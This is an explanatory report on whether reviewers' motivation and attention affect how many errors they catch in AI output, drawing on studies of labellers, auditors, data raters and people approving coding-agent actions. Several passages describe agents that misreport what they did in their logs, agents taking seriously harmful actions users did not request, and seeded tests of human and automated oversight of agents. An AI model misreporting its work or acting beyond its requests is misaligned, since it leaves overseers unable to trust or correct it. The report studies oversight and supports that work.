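| Checking isn't worth the effort | Little change | Little change | Rises once they know about it | Rises, but less where errors are rare | Depends on what checking costs and finds there |
| Interest has faded | No lasting change | No change, or a fall if the pay feels controlling | Rises if they enjoy finding errors | Rises if they accept the purpose, even if the task stays dull | Rises until the new task gets dull too |

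A rise in the error rate is the least informative test, because every explanation predicts that reviewers will improve at least somewhat. A rest is a good test for tired attention. Restoring a sense of purpose helps separate motivation from rarity and trust, but not from economy of effort, because a reviewer who cares more about the consequences also has more to gain from catching an error. To separate those two, an employer could try the same changes on a queue with many errors and one with few. If reviewers are weighing effort against benefit, reminding them how errors affect people should help mainly where errors are common. Making the checking itself more interesting should still help where errors are rare.

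## Does a more motivated reviewer catch more errors?

A rater who gets bored might look less closely at each answer and miss more errors. Or the rater might check each answer as carefully as before but stop sooner, in which case the employer gets fewer answers checked, but no less accurately. Researchers have looked for both effects in students, employees, image labellers and auditors, but apparently not in people who look for errors in AI output.

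### Motivation and the quality of work

The broadest evidence comes from *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014), a meta-analysis of 183 samples totaling 212,468 people from schools, workplaces and physical activities such as sport. People with more intrinsic motivation tended to perform better. After a correction for imprecise measurement, the correlation was 0.35 for the quality of people's work and 0.26 for the quantity. With a correlation of 0.35, about 61% of the more motivated half of a group would do better work than the median person, compared with 39% of the less motivated half.

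Financial incentives predicted quantity better than quality, the opposite of intrinsic motivation. Cerasoli and his co-authors combined their results with an earlier meta-analysis of financial incentives to estimate how much each kind of motivation adds to the other in predicting performance. For quality, intrinsic motivation had a weight of 0.35 and incentives 0.06. For quantity, incentives had a weight of 0.33 and intrinsic motivation 0.24. In review work, quantity is roughly the number of outputs a person gets through, while the catch rate is a measure of quality. So if reviewers lose interest, paying them more may maintain the number of outputs they review without restoring their scrutiny.

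The 0.35 correlation probably overstates the link between motivation and the catch rate, though. Across all kinds of performance, the correlation was 0.39 for subjective measures, such as a supervisor's rating, but 0.26 for objective ones. Supervisors may simply rate enthusiastic people more highly. Performance could also affect motivation, since people tend to enjoy what they are good at, and Cerasoli and colleagues accept that each may influence the other.

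Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the objective figure applied to them and were due entirely to motivation, a reviewer one standard deviation below average in motivation would catch about 56%. That drop of about four points is worth worrying about if the errors are dangerous, but it is much smaller than the drop if a reviewer approved everything unread.

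The link also seems to depend on how people are paid. The correlation was 0.30 when an incentive depended directly on performance and 0.45 when it depended less directly, as with a salary. This may be because someone who gets a bonus for each result has a reason to do well even without any interest in the task. But the higher figure comes from only eight samples, and they varied widely.

### Labelling cells, with and without a purpose

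Experiments, unlike correlations, can show whether motivation comes first. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 people in the United States and India to mark cells in medical images through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first image paid ten cents and each further one paid a cent less, down to two cents, so workers had to keep deciding whether to continue.

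All three groups did the same task, but each got a different introduction. The first group was told that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers, and was thanked. The second was told only that they were marking "objects of interest". The third was told the same, and was also warned that nobody would record their work. The last two columns of the table show the share of cells that the average worker marked within five pixels of the centre and within two pixels.

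| What workers heard | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked within five pixels | Cells marked within two pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work helps cancer researchers | 80.6% | 45.6% | 93.0% | 67.6% |
| No purpose | 76.2% | 37.1% | 90.4% | 65.1% |
| Nobody will record the work | 72.3% | 34.3% | 88.3% | 61.4% |

The purpose mainly led people to label more images. It also seems to have made them slightly more accurate, but most of that difference disappears when every image counts equally, which gives more weight to the people who labelled many. With that weighting, the gain on the two-pixel measure was less than one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. The warning, by contrast, lowered accuracy by about seven points but had no clear effect on how many images people labelled.

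People in the third group didn't rate the task as less meaningful or less enjoyable than the second group did, although their drop in accuracy looks like a loss of motivation. They were in a similar position to the statistics tutors who doubted that their comments helped. Chandler and Kapelner's simpler explanation for the drop is that nobody has an incentive to mark cells carefully if the marks won't be checked. In the simple model of a reviewer's choice, that is a fall in V, the value of finding an error, rather than a fall in interest. People who knew their work would be thrown away still found nearly nine tenths of the cells.

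Among American workers, the cancer story raised ratings of how meaningful the task was by 1.3 points on a five-point scale, but ratings of enjoyment by only 0.3. This result is therefore better evidence about internalized motivation than about intrinsic motivation.

Dropouts complicate both results. Those who left after the warning would probably have done poor work, so the warning's true effect may be larger than seven points. The cancer story may have kept some half-hearted workers who would otherwise have left, and their work could have hidden a real gain in accuracy among the rest.

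Accuracy also fell by about 14 points after a person's tenth image, compared with the first five. Chandler and Kapelner suspect that the people who labelled the most images had been rushing, so the drop may not reflect boredom. The pay had also fallen to two cents by the ninth image.

Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues found a clearer benefit for accuracy in their 2011 paper, *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*. They varied pay and purpose separately while workers on the same marketplace counted infected cells. Presenting the work as a way to help others could improve its quality, while higher pay did not. Earlier research had mostly found that higher pay makes people more willing to accept a task or quicker to finish it. The benefit of purpose may be clearer here than in Chandler and Kapelner's study partly because telling an infected cell from a healthy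 one takes more judgment than clicking on every cell in view.

In *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (2019), unpaid volunteers also classified images more accurately if they got a clearer statement of the task's scientific objectives. The researchers inferred that these volunteers were more willing to put effort into the difficult part of the task. But the clearer statement also seems to have changed who took part, which may explain some of the improvement.

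### Auditors who remember why they like the job

Cells are visible, but many errors in AI output look plausible until someone compares them with other evidence. Financial auditors face a similar problem when they check a company's estimates, such as how fast its sales will grow. The company's managers may benefit from a particular answer and can usually give a reasonable-sounding argument for it.

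In *How Does Intrinsic Motivation Improve Auditor Judgment in Complex Audit Tasks?*, Kadous and Zhou (2019) prompted some auditors to think about their intrinsic motivation before they examined a complex estimate. These auditors ranked reasons for liking their job, such as enjoyment or learning, by importance. They took in a wider range of information, processed it more deeply and asked for more of the relevant additional evidence. They were also better at recognizing that the estimate was biased, and how they handled the information statistically accounted for this improvement.

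Of the experiments on motivation and checking, this one is probably the most relevant to reviewers of AI output, because the auditors had to find a problem in work that somebody had presented as sound. But the prompt only reminded auditors of motivation they already had, so a reviewer who no longer likes anything about the job would have little to be reminded of.

Zhou (2018), in *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, used the same prompt to study a different weakness, the tendency to reach the findings one's employer prefers. The analysis covered 149 auditors, nearly all experienced seniors, who judged whether a client's forecast of revenue growth was reasonable. Some first learned that their firm worried about costly investigations into explanations the client hadn't offered, and others that it worried about auditors accepting the client's explanations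 uncritically. The auditors could then open any of 14 pieces of evidence. Six supported the forecast, six counted against it and two were neutral, which was fairly clear from their titles.

Auditors who had ranked reasons for liking their job were less influenced by their firm's worries than auditors who had ranked reasons for eating at a restaurant. They opened relatively more of the evidence against the conclusion their firm seemed to prefer, and they were less inclined to interpret the evidence in its favour. A third group also ranked the restaurant reasons but learned that someone would assess their reasoning against auditing standards, which did not make them less one-sided.

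The auditors in the first group had just been thinking about auditing, while the others had been thinking about restaurants, so any reminder of their profession might have had the same effect. The third group's result counts somewhat against this explanation, since those auditors had also thought about professional standards and did no better.

Zhou deliberately made the case ambiguous, so the experiment measured how even-handed the auditors were, not how many errors they caught. More even-handed auditors should object more often in a firm that worries about wasted effort, but less often in one that worries about uncritical acceptance, because there they look harder at the evidence in the client's favour. An employer who hopes motivated reviewers will object more often might therefore be disappointed even when those reviewers are judging better.

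People also differ in how much they enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Griffith, Kadous and Young (2021), in *Improving Complex Audit Judgments*, analysed 11 studies and found that auditors with a greater need for cognition made better complex judgments. They also found that prompting auditors to aim for accuracy improved their judgments, especially among those who enjoyed thinking less. A clear goal may therefore make up for some of the interest a reviewer lacks, at least for a short task.

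Finding an error is also of little use if the reviewer doesn't report it. *It Goes Without Saying* describes research in which junior auditors were more willing to tell their superiors about possible problems when their leaders emphasized intrinsic goals over extrinsic ones, whether the problem was clear or ambiguous. So motivation might lead reviewers to report more errors without noticing more, and an employer who counts only the reports couldn't tell whether reviewers had noticed more.

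### Does motivation stop attention from fading?

Ranking a list may help for the next half hour, but many reviewers work all day. Motivation could slow the decline in their attention, or it could just raise the starting level. If it only raises the starting level, a keen reviewer who starts at a catch rate of 85% and a bored one who starts at 75% would lose the same number of percentage points by the end of a session.

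In earlier work, Esterman and colleagues found that when people could win or lose money throughout a task that required sustained attention, they did better overall, but their performance still declined over time. One explanation is that people's attention runs out and no reward can restore it. But people who earn money steadily also have less left to win as the end approaches, so their motivation might have declined along with their attention. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016), Esterman, Grosso and colleagues found that performance could hold up better when people had a reward to look forward to.

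*Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra* reports that in a long task of picking out visual targets, money improved accuracy and reduced missed responses only once people's alertness had dropped. At least some of what looks like exhausted attention therefore seems recoverable.

These experiments used money, and interest may not work the same way. A reward can stay equally valuable until the end of the session, but a reviewer who is curious about the first answer may no longer be curious by the two-hundredth. The link that Dewar and colleagues found between intrinsic motivation and better detection is more relevant, but it shows that interested people detected more signals, not that interest kept their detection from declining.

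### Keen reviewers who still miss errors

Motivation can get a reviewer to look, but skill largely determines what they find. Roughly,

catch rate = share of outputs checked × chance that a check finds the error

The skilled reviewer who finds 80% of the errors in the answers they read will catch only 40% overall if boredom leads them to skip half of the answers. An eager beginner who reads every answer but recognizes only 35% of the errors still catches fewer. Because the beginner already reads everything, more enthusiasm can help only by making each check more thorough, and it won't teach them what a subtle error looks like. Similarly, Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the weakest AI spent the longest on each application but were right only about as often as the AI itself.

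Employers can easily mistake an improvement in skill for one in motivation. Kaveti and Akbar (2020), in *Role of Intrinsic Motivation in User Interface Design to Enhance Worker Performance*, used self-determination theory to redesign a task in which online workers marked fish, starfish and sponges in underwater photographs. The new version explained how the work would help protect marine life, and it required workers to pass a test with examples of difficult cases before they could start. These workers reported more enjoyment and felt more competent than those who did the basic version, and they marked the photographs more accurately. But the test both taught people the task and kept out those who did badly, so accuracy might have improved just as much without the message about marine life.

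Motivated people can also put their effort into defending the wrong answer. *The Effects of Future Identity and Utility Value* describes an experiment that encouraged some auditors to picture a future career outside auditing and to see audit tasks as useful in many kinds of job. These auditors thought more about the task, but used the extra thought to support the client's claims and performed worse than auditors whose thinking challenged those claims. A reviewer of AI output could likewise work hard to make sense of a wrong answer.

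Interest can also draw reviewers away from the outputs most likely to contain errors, as it may have done when the statistics tutors chose the chats they found stimulating. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 1,000 of 10,000 outputs. Errors appear in 1% of the 2,000 entertaining outputs and 3% of the 8,000 dull ones. A keen reviewer who checks 1,000 entertaining outputs and finds 90% of their errors catches nine. A bored reviewer who checks 1,000 outputs at random and finds only 60% of their errors catches about 16. No experiment seems to have measured how often reviewers favor interesting outputs over error-prone ones, but they can only do so when they choose their own cases, a freedom that self-determination theory recommends.

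### Which kinds of checking depend on motivation

More motivated reviewers probably catch somewhat more errors, though the effect seems to vary a good deal with the task. It should be weakest when the errors are in plain view and the procedure is fixed, such as when comparing grades with an answer key. In such tasks, motivation may mostly affect how much people check. Reviewers who must decide which evidence to look for and when to stop have many more opportunities to cut the work short unnoticed. The experiments with auditors suggest that motivation makes more difference in this kind of work. Checking an agent's plan or a long AI-written report is much more like auditing an estimate than like comparing grades with an answer key.

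The evidence is less clear about which kind of motivation matters. The auditors thought about enjoyment and learning, while the image labellers were mostly told about a purpose for their work. Nobody seems to have compared these two kinds of motivation on the same checking task. The benefit was more reliable among the auditors, but that could be due to the motivation, the task or the people.

In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments that involve AI. In both, auditors would either estimate a bank's likely loan losses themselves or have generative AI do it. The first experiment would then measure junior auditors' motivation. The second would use more senior auditors and give some of them a list of reasons for liking their job, as Kadous and Zhou did, before measuring judgment on a further task.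 If AI harms auditors' judgment by lowering their motivation, the list should improve judgment most among those who used AI. But the further task isn't a review of what the AI produced, so even a clear result wouldn't show whether more motivated auditors would catch more of the AI's errors.

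## How do today's human feedback and audit jobs treat reviewers' motivation?

Financial auditors belong to an established profession and know what their judgment is for, whereas many people who rate AI answers for a living don't know which model they are training or whether they will have work next week. An AI agent usually works for the person who approves its actions, so that person has good reason to want it to behave well. But the agent may ask for permission dozens of times a day, and people nearly always say yes.

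Most of the evidence about raters comes from journalists and worker surveys, while most of the evidence about approvals comes from a company that makes one of the agents. Nearly all of it is about people who work with AI output, but none of it measures both motivation and catch rate in the same people.

### Pay and insecurity

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. AWU-CWA is a union for people who work for Google's parent company. Both organisations campaign for better conditions, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. A worker with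 the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week effectively earns less than $12 an hour.

Other raters earn far more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers who hire programmers, lawyers and journalists to train AI models at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Mercor, one of these brokers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised pay for jobs open to Americans. In early December 2026, the best-paying platform typically offered over four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, advertised rates ranged from $24 to $300 an hour.

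A higher wage doesn't make the job more secure. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* summarises a *Wired* investigation into GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters to Google. GlobalLogic at first paid its "super raters", who included writers and teachers, $28 to $32 an hour, but later hired more through other firms for $18 to $22. Workers also alleged that they were training a system that could replace them. In the union's survey, 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to do their own jobs, and 52% believed it would do somebody else's.

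This seems more likely to harm internalized motivation than interest. Reviewers can enjoy comparing answers even if they expect to lose the job, but it is hard for them to accept the work's purpose as their own if that purpose is to make their profession unnecessary.

One rater's story fits this only in part. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a woman it calls Katya, who had lost her marketing work to ChatGPT. Mercor hired her to write questions that people might ask a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging them. She had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her whose AI she was training or why. The job seemed likely to frustrate all three needs in self-determination theory, yet she liked it. She found working with the model interesting, thought the pay was good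 and felt she had a real job.

The project stopped without warning after two days, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. When Mercor offered her another project on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes later, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. This time she rated conversations between a chatbot and people who seemed to be practising their English. Two days is too short to show whether her interest would have lasted, and writing criteria leaves more room for judgment than ticking boxes. But her experience suggests that job insecurity can tire reviewers even when the work is interesting.

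### Time limits, scores and unknown users

Many raters get an estimated time for each task. In the union's survey, more than half of the raters who had one felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A deadline can make people feel controlled, but it also limits what they can check, however motivated they are. If verifying the facts in an answer takes six minutes and the rater has four, some errors will get through. A low catch rate under a tight time limit is therefore weak evidence that raters have lost interest.

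Competence suffers too. In the same survey, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. According to Android Authority, people who rate Google's Gemini model received new instructions to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about what they didn't know. Google replied that raters do a wide range of tasks across many products. A rater without a medical background can judge whether a medical answer is clear. But if the answer is clear and wrong, the rating may reinforce the error, and the rater will probably never find out.

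Employers often can't compare ratings with an answer key, so they look for other signs of quality. One is an agreement score, the share of a rater's choices that match those of other raters. Another is the rater's accuracy on test items with known answers, hidden among the ordinary ones. Both could give raters the feedback they lack, but a rater who sees only a score, or a warning that it is too low, learns little about how to improve. The union's report lists unclear evaluation metrics as one way workers lack control over their jobs.

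Scoring raters on agreement can also penalize scrutiny. If only three in ten raters notice a subtle factual error, one who marks the answer down for it will disagree with about seven in ten colleagues. A rater whose future work depends on agreement therefore has a reason to guess what the others will say.

Raters often have little contact with the people who use the model or with one another. One woman who has worked with GlobalLogic's raters estimates in The Nation that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers, spread across seven to ten contractors. Fortune (2025) reports a complaint that raters had been illegally silenced. The leader of one team said that GlobalLogic introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. The complaint gives only one side of the dispute, but a place to talk to colleagues may be one of the few things in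 this job that meet the need for relatedness. In its report on data workers in Asia and Africa, GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, calls for ways to give workers a collective voice.

### What careless ratings do to a model

Developers often turn ratings into a training signal with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score. The gap between two scores depends on how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

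score of A − score of B = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the share of ratings that favour A. The right-hand side is the log-odds. It is zero when ratings are evenly split, and it grows as more of them favour A.

Suppose careful raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.39. Now suppose 30% of ratings come from people who have stopped reading and click at random. The better answer's share becomes

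0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%

and the log-odds fall to 0.90. The model still learns which answer is better, but the gap looks about a third smaller. The better answer's lead over an even split is now 21 percentage points instead of 30, so the developer needs about twice as many ratings to detect it as reliably. Those extra ratings won't restore the size of the gap.

Random clicking does the most damage where careful people agree most. If 99% of careful raters would reject a dangerous answer, the log-odds of rejection should be about 4.60. With 30% of ratings random, the share of ratings that reject the answer falls to about 84% and the log-odds to 1.68. That share can't rise above 85% even if every careful rater rejects the answer, so the model can't learn that some mistakes are far worse than others.

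A figure of 30% is plausible for unscreened data. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) had workers evaluate AI answers to labour-market tasks without telling them that an AI had written the answers, and discarded and replaced about 43% of the data first collected. The reasons included repetitive ratings, contradictory responses and very little time spent on a page. They also included implausible estimates of how long a task would take, so the 43% isn't a count of random ratings. A developer who screens as strictly should be able to remove many random clickers.

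A rater who consistently uses the same shortcut is harder to spot. Suppose the inattentive raters always choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough. The table compares the share of ratings in each case, with the log-odds in brackets.

| Two answers | Everyone careful | 30% click at random | 30% choose the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better one is longer: share choosing it | 80% (1.39) | 71% (0.90) | 86% (1.82) |
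| The better one is shorter: share choosing it | 80% (1.39) | 71% (0.90) | 56% (0.24) |
| They are equally good: share choosing the longer | 50% (0) | 50% (0) | 65% (0.62) |

The model now learns that length is good in itself. When the quality gap is harder to see, it can even learn to prefer the worse answer. If only 65% of careful raters prefer the better, shorter answer, that answer gets 45.5% of all ratings and loses. The same happens whenever fewer than about 71% of careful raters prefer it. Collecting more data only makes the developer more certain of the wrong result.

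Agreement scores don't catch these raters either. In an invented example where the longer answer is better half the time, a careful rater in this group agrees with a randomly chosen colleague on about 63% of items. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading agrees on 65%, because people who use the same shortcut always agree with each other. Hidden test items whose correct answer is the shorter one would expose the shortcut, but only if the employer thought to include them.

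### Handing the job to a chatbot

Raters can also use a chatbot as another consistent shortcut. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and co-authors that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of Prolific participants said they used such models for open-ended questions.

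Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed some that seemed to come from a chatbot. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed such answers, which suggests that some of the others had missed them. The most common clues were a style typical of AI and unusually fast work. Most of those who noticed the problem had expected it, but their defences were weak. For example, disabling copy and paste slows cheating but doesn't prevent it.

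These figures are about writing. A chatbot saves much less effort when raters only click on one of two answers, though it would be more tempting where they also have to explain their choice. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, so outsourcing isn't limited to poorly paid people with no interest in the subject.

Ratings that a reviewer outsources to a chatbot might not look bad. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers labeled texts from earlier studies with copy and paste disabled. Language models agreed with other human annotators more often than these crowdworkers did. A bored rater who secretly used a chatbot could therefore improve their agreement score. But developers want human ratings partly to correct models' mistakes, and a chatbot may well make the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

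Employers sometimes provide the shortcut by showing annotators an AI's suggested label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. Those who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the AI's label. AI models graded against these labels appeared much more accurate than when they were graded against labels from annotators who saw no suggestions.

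If the annotators had simply been saving effort, they should have finished sooner, but they did not. It seems more likely that the suggestions changed their minds. Self-determination theory holds that feeling competent supports motivation, so it does not easily explain why the annotators felt more competent while their labels became less independent.

### Checking what an agent has done

People who oversee agents may audit a log of what the agent did, review code it wrote, or approve its actions one at a time. The table compares these jobs with rating work. The comparison is an inference from how each job is set up, since nobody asked the reviewers about their needs.

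| Job | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating answers | Guidelines and time limits leave little choice | Scores, but few explanations | The client and the users are often unknown |
| Auditing logs | Free to choose where to look, but too late to prevent harm | Problems are easy to miss in a long record | Depends on who acts on the findings |
| Reviewing code | Can ask for changes or rewrite it | Tests give quick feedback, but only on what they cover | Colleagues and users, but no human author |
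| Approving actions | Yes or no, whenever the agent stops to ask | A good refusal can look like a pointless delay | Mostly protecting one's own work |

An AI agent's log may contain its written reasoning, its plans, the tools it used and the messages it exchanged with other programs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce this dense material quickly and can misreport what they did. An auditor who relies on the agent's own summary may therefore miss the problems the audit is meant to find. It can be impossible to tell from the log even something as simple as why the agent changed its plan.

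Mitchell and colleagues cite research on code review in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers could also become so detached from the code that they struggled to fix simple problems. Relying on plans and tests is reasonable for someone short of time, so it doesn't necessarily mean a loss of interest.

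Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Users who had stopped caring what the agent did would presumably approve nearly all of its plans too.

People can have opinions about a plan, which should support their sense of autonomy. A plan is also more likely to need changing than a routine command, and rejecting it early can save hours of work. So self-determination theory and economy of effort both predict the difference in how people respond to plans and commands. A rejected plan doesn't necessarily contain an error, since the user may just prefer another approach.

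The 97% also leaves out requests that people have chosen not to see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that allows some commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, a deliberately planted or "seeded" error. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to just under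 90%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop may reflect fading scrutiny, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. People who click without reading reach 50 requests sooner, so the late group may have included more of them. Fatigue and the expectation that nothing will go wrong could also explain a drop.

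More importantly, the catch rate was low from the beginning. If everyone had kept up the early rate, the testers would still have missed about 83% of the commands. Many either never read the requests closely or didn't recognize the danger. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would not have harmed them, and might have been more careful with their own files.

Anthropic published these results to justify letting the automated check replace most approval requests by default, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. Its data from ordinary use also favor the automated check. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose which mode to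 work in, and the two groups may have had different tasks. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but notes that the automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Decline, or a better use of attention?

Experienced Claude Code users are more likely to approve all of its actions automatically, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent and typically lasts about 45 seconds. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

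Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check every step in advance, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users still pay attention, but to the overall direction of the work rather than to each command. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable account, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. But most turns probably don't need interrupting, so that figure doesn't show neglect.

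Interruptions may have risen partly because the agent no longer stops to ask, so users who would have said no have to interrupt it instead. People who reach 750 sessions probably also differ from those who gave up after ten, so the comparison doesn't show how any one user changed.

Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by the user's reason. In 32%, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. None of the five most common reasons is specifically about safety. Experienced users seem to care a good deal about whether the agent finishes the job, and they notice when it is making no progress. A single dangerous command in a job that is otherwise going well is much easier to miss.

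So experience probably improves how people use their attention, but mainly for problems that get in the way of their own goals. People can also be right to intervene less when the agent gets better. Among the company's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

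Mitchell and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They argue that overseeing AI makes people worse at it, because long use of AI wears away the abilities that good oversight needs. Their argument starts from the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, although people still expect the operator to take over when the machine fails. An AI agent makes this worse because its user wants the task finished but has to keep stopping to judge whether each step is safe.

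Reviewers' approvals could also create a feedback loop that spreads the damage beyond the individual reviewer. Developers may treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well. A tired reviewer approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so training on those approvals rewards such plans. The next version then produces more of them, which makes it even easier to approve without reading. This can happen without anyone intending it, as with the preference for longer answers in the earlier example, but here the model's output also changes how carefully people read.

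Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize as they happen. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adapt.

The second objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but argues that people need the abilities that have weakened in order to use an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can make them trust a wrong action. Better software also can't help someone who has been approving requests for too many hours, or who never knew enough to judge them.

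The third objection is that well-aligned AI won't need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, and that training on human preferences can't guarantee it if the preferences come from inattentive people. Users tend to like fluent, agreeable answers even when they make users less critical.

The feedback loop is plausible, and the ratings example shows how a consistent bias could start it. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that presents the loop as a possibility and doesn't measure it. Much of its evidence for lost skill comes from people who used AI to do their work, not from people who checked AI's work. Someone who looks for an agent's mistakes all day might even get better at finding them, if they learn which of their objections were right. The evidence from medicine is also mixed, since the later colonoscopy trial found no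 significant loss of skill.

The paper focuses more on skill and attention than on motivation. Its long list of remedies includes training, breaks and planted errors, but also roles in which people want to oversee well and are rewarded for it. A more practical challenge than perfect alignment is that an automated check may do a particular job better than people. In the test with dangerous commands, both tired and fresh people did worse than the software.

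### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, guard against relying on it too much, and override or reverse it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

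High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and grading students, so a university that used AI to grade exams would probably have to comply. An ordinary coding agent generally wouldn't count as high-risk, and people who rate chatbot answers for training aren't overseers in this sense. The Act originally set a deadline of August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2027 for AI in products that already had their own safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

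In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Article 14 is mostly about causal power and epistemic access. It touches on self-control by calling for overseers to stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine, but it doesn't require them to want to find errors. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules rarely consider whether a person can realistically meet them at every decision. A grader with 15 seconds per answer might not have time to read it, even if they understood overreliance and had full authority to change any grade.

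## How can real scrutiny be told from going through the motions?

The number of outputs reviewed and the share approved barely change when scrutiny drops sharply. A university that wanted to show that people really check its AI's grades would probably still start with these figures, because it already has them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 grades are wrong and the reviewer never rejects a correct one. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors approves 98.4% of the grades. If the catch rate falls to 40%, three times as many errors get through, but the approval rate rises only to 99.2%. A reviewer who still caught 80% would also approve 99.2% if the AI made 10 errors instead of 20.

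Counting finished reviews doesn't show whether reviewers scrutinized the work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that overloaded reviewers keep approving at the usual pace, so their institution seems to outsiders to be working. Some approve in batches. Others rely on signals such as an applicant's reputation, which is harder to spot because their decisions still vary from case to case.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

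In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants had to run automatic checks before handing it over. They were told that the checks covered only basic functionality. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks.

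Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 (79%) of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident about the defects they missed as about those they resolved.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required step, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A reviewer who runs ten tests may be working hard, but if none of them includes a refund, the review is still perfunctory.

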